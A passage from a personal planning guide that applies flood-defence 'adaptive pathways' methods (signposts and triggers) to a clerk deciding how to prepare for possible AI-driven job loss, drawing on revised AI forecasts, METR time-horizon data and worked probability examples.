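The clerk chose a plan using odds and scores guessed in December 2026. Some of those guesses will look wrong within a year or two, so the clerk also has to decide when to review the plan and what would justify changing it.

Flood engineers face a similar problem, because defences take years to build and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for such cases and tries it on a model of the Rhine delta. Planners immediately do whatever is worth doing however fast the sea rises, list the actions they might need later, and decide in advance what would make them take each one. To do this, they choose observations to monitor, called signposts, and set a trigger for each, which is the value at which they will act.

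The method draws on assumption-based planning, which starts from an existing plan and identifies the assumptions that would make it fail if they proved false. The clerk's mixed plan needs a signpost for each of these assumptions: that claims work will last until the evening course ends, that AI won't soon do what the course teaches, and that the employer will keep matching pension payments.

A trigger can lead to four kinds of action. A defensive action protects the plan without changing it, such as adding a month to the clerk's reserve. A corrective action adjusts the plan, perhaps by switching to another course. A capitalizing action takes advantage of good news, such as a new public benefit that lets the clerk hold less cash. If a central assumption has clearly failed, the planner reassesses the whole plan.

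Support for this method comes mostly from reasoning. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier warning that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works. The Dutch government's Delta Programme, which prepares the country for floods and drought, adopted the approach but was not yet using its full monitoring system in 2018.

### A schedule with dates

Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, start from the point when a plan would stop being good enough and subtract the time needed to prepare the next action. This gives the last moment to decide.

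Suppose the clerk has $4,800 in the reserve after a year and would need $15,000, or six months of essentials, before losing their job. If they gave up the $400 a month they keep for enjoyment, they could save $800 a month and would reach $15,000 in nearly 13 months. With only six months' warning, they would reach $9,600. The clerk therefore has to start saving before any signpost is alarming.

| Date | What the clerk does |
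|---|---|
| December 2026 | Starts the pension match, reserve and course, and writes down the assumptions and triggers |
| Every three months from March 2027 | Spends an hour checking the signposts |
| December 2027 | Revises the odds and scores, and decides whether to pay for the second year of the course |
| December 2028 | Finishes the course, moves its $500 a month to the reserve and looks for jobs that use the new skills |
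| December 2031 | Writes a new list of futures, since neither early future can still arrive on the original timetable |

The Delta Programme also updates its plans every six years, and ten experts watch for anything that can't wait until then.

### Why headline forecasts make poor triggers

The AI Futures Project published four revisions of its forecasts in less than a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group had in April. The group said this change came more from improvements to its model than from new evidence, though Kokotajlo did think events were running somewhat behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Readers of the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* could easily have concluded that AI progress had slowed.

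By April 2026 forecast dates were moving earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites faster progress in coding, including a strong result from Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts hadn't changed much and that they felt somewhat more confident, partly because three methods gave similar dates. Less than three months later they made their sharp move to 2027, after METR estimated an acceleration that their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance.

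| Revision | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI can do all of a leading AI company's coding | Three to five years later than in April 2025 |
| April 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo's median is November 2027, Lifland's January 2030 |
| November 2026 | AI can replace a company's best human researchers | All the authors think it likely in 2027 |

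The November milestone is harder to reach than the earlier one, so a reader comparing only the years would underestimate the change. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

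Suppose someone rebuilds their life each time the evidence shifts. After reading *AI 2027* in April 2025, they stop paying into a pension and give up an employer match of $150 a month. At the end of December they restart the pension payments and enrol in a degree, paying $6,000 for the first term. In April they drop out and stop the pension payments again. They have no reason to change anything in August, but in November they cash in an old $20,000 retirement account and pay a 10% penalty.

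They have lost $2,250 in matching over 15 months, $6,000 in fees and the $2,000 penalty, a total of $10,250 before income tax, and they have no qualification or reserve. If the November forecast is right and their pay soon stops, they will be worse prepared than someone who had saved the $6,000.

Most of these revisions were small compared with the uncertainty the forecasters reported. Between the start of 2026 and August, Lifland's median for automated coding moved about two years earlier, but the 80% interval in August still ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

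Like waiting a year for news, revising the odds is useful only if it changes which plan is best. The clerk's mixed plan ranked first under the odds of the believer in early AI and almost tied for first under the doubter's, so moving between those odds gives the clerk no good reason to abandon it. The November update could still justify a change for someone who had been ignoring AI, if it moved their odds past the one-in-three threshold in the earlier three-plan example.

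The Delta Programme treats uncertain early signals in much the same way. It commissioned more research when there were signs that the sea might rise faster than its scenarios assumed, but did not yet speed up any construction. A person can likewise respond to a new forecast by redoing their table before spending any money.

### Comparing the signposts

A good signpost is measurable, gives few false alarms, and leaves enough time to act. Haasnoot and colleagues add that it must convince the people who have to act on it. They find that measures of an outside cause, such as global sea level, often give earlier and clearer signals. Measures of the damage, such as flood losses, are affected by many other things, but people find them more convincing. AI capability is an outside cause in this sense, while job vacancies in your occupation are closer to a measure of the damage. The warning times below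 are rough guesses.

| Signpost | Likely warning | How it can mislead | Recent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | A year or more | They measure software tasks, which may be unlike your job | Up to 27 hours |
| Share of your own tasks AI completes unaided | Months to years | The sample is small, and employers may keep people for other reasons | You have to test this yourself |
| Hiring and pay in your occupation | Months | Recessions and high interest rates also reduce hiring | Young people's employment in exposed American jobs was 19% behind by June 2026, with base pay hardly affected |
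| Employer announcements | Weeks to months | The stated reason may not be the real one | About 5,000 American layoffs a month that companies attribute to AI |
| Public support | Months, once a law passes | Many proposals never become law | Depends on where you live |

METR gives people and AI systems the same tasks and times the people. The 27 hours mentioned earlier is a model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months (log₂(2,000/27), or 6.2, doublings).

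The trend is more reliable than the horizons. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that large would lengthen or shorten the 22 months by only about four.

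It is much harder to know what the horizon means for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times longer than the tasks OpenAI's agents handled in practice and 41 times longer than those at Google. If the OpenAI gap stayed the same, real work would lag the chart by about five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam finds the gap has been growing, so the delay could be much longer. The comparison relies on Naam's reconstruction of the METR figures, and Anthropic, which has released less data, may be further ahead.

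Equal multiples don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's newest tests also include work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI designed for them were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

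Even a specialist can read too much into one result. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a middle range of about 15 to 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. November's 27 hours falls within the original range, although METR had added harder tasks by then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

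METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate every job. The human times are closer to a new hire's than to an experienced worker's, the tasks are mostly technical, and most jobs involve other people and results that a computer can't score. A claims clerk can use a rising horizon as a reason to test their own tasks again, but not as an estimate of when their job will disappear.

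For that test, the clerk could pick twenty typical tasks at random, give them to a current AI system, and count the results they could hand over without correction. They should use invented customer details or a system their employer has approved. If AI could do half the clerk's work, the count would fall between 6 and 14 about 96% of the time. A rise from 9 to 11 could therefore easily be chance, while a rise from 5 to 15 probably reflects a real improvement.

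Results can differ greatly within one workplace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents were speeding up the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents finished 46% of multi-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). An average for an occupation could hide similar differences between two people with the same job title.

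### When to act on one signpost and when to wait for two

Suppose there is a 15% chance that the clerk's occupation starts to decline this year. A fall in vacancies would reach the trigger in 80% of declines, but also in 20% of years without one, perhaps because of a recession. If the trigger is met, the chance of a real decline is

0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 41%

The clerk can also use the test of their own tasks. If it reaches its trigger in 70% of declines and 10% of other years, the chance of a decline rises to 83% when both triggers are met. But someone who always waits for both will miss 44% of declines. The calculation assumes the false alarms are unrelated. Hiring figures and employer announcements would be a worse pair, because one recession could set off both.

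A single trigger is therefore enough for a small step that the clerk can reverse, such as saving more, but it makes sense to wait for two before leaving an occupation. The numbers in these triggers are illustrations, and each person should replace them with their own.

| What the person observes | What they do |
|---|---|
| Entry-level vacancies in their field are 30% lower than a year ago for two quarters running | Add three months of expenses to the reserve target |
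| AI completes 12 of their 20 tasks unaided in two tests running | Spend a month investigating neighbouring jobs |
| Both of the above | Start training for the most promising of those jobs |
| Their employer freezes hiring in their department | Put off any new loan or house purchase for six months |
| A law grants them a benefit of a known amount from a known date | Reduce the reserve by what the benefit would cover |
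| Vacancies and pay in their field rise for two years while AI's share of their tasks stays flat | Move new savings from the reserve to a pension |

### How reviews go wrong

The more often people check a signpost, the more false alarms they will see. If a signpost has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, someone who checks every month for five years has a 95% chance of at least one. Checking every three months reduces this to 64%. Requiring the same reading twice in a row reduces the chance much further but adds three months to the delay, so this rule suits a signpost that gives plenty of warning.

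A trigger can also come too late to be useful. If the clerk waits to start building a reserve until their company announces layoffs, they might get a few weeks' notice when they need 13 months. They could set an earlier trigger, or cut their spending now to reduce the time they need.

Once a trigger is met, the clerk may be tempted to explain it away by deciding that vacancies fell because of the season, or that the twenty tasks were unusually easy. Sometimes the measurement really is at fault. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The clerk can allow for such cases by writing down beforehand which faults would cancel a trigger, and by comparing vacancies with the same season a year earlier. A friend with a copy of the list can point out when the clerk makes up a new excuse, like those Harold Camping's followers made each time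 a predicted date passed.

The same discipline applies to good news. Someone who has told their friends that AI will soon end paid work may find it embarrassing to restart pension contributions after two years of rising job vacancies. If they planned for that result, they can restart them without admitting they were foolish.

Copying someone else's triggers can be as harmful as having none. A rule to start retraining once the reserve reaches six months would leave the single renter from the earlier reserve calculations with too little saved, and would make the couple who lost one of two jobs wait longer than necessary. Acting on a 30% chance can be reasonable for a forecaster with large savings and no children but reckless for a parent with a mortgage, even if the two agree about every date.
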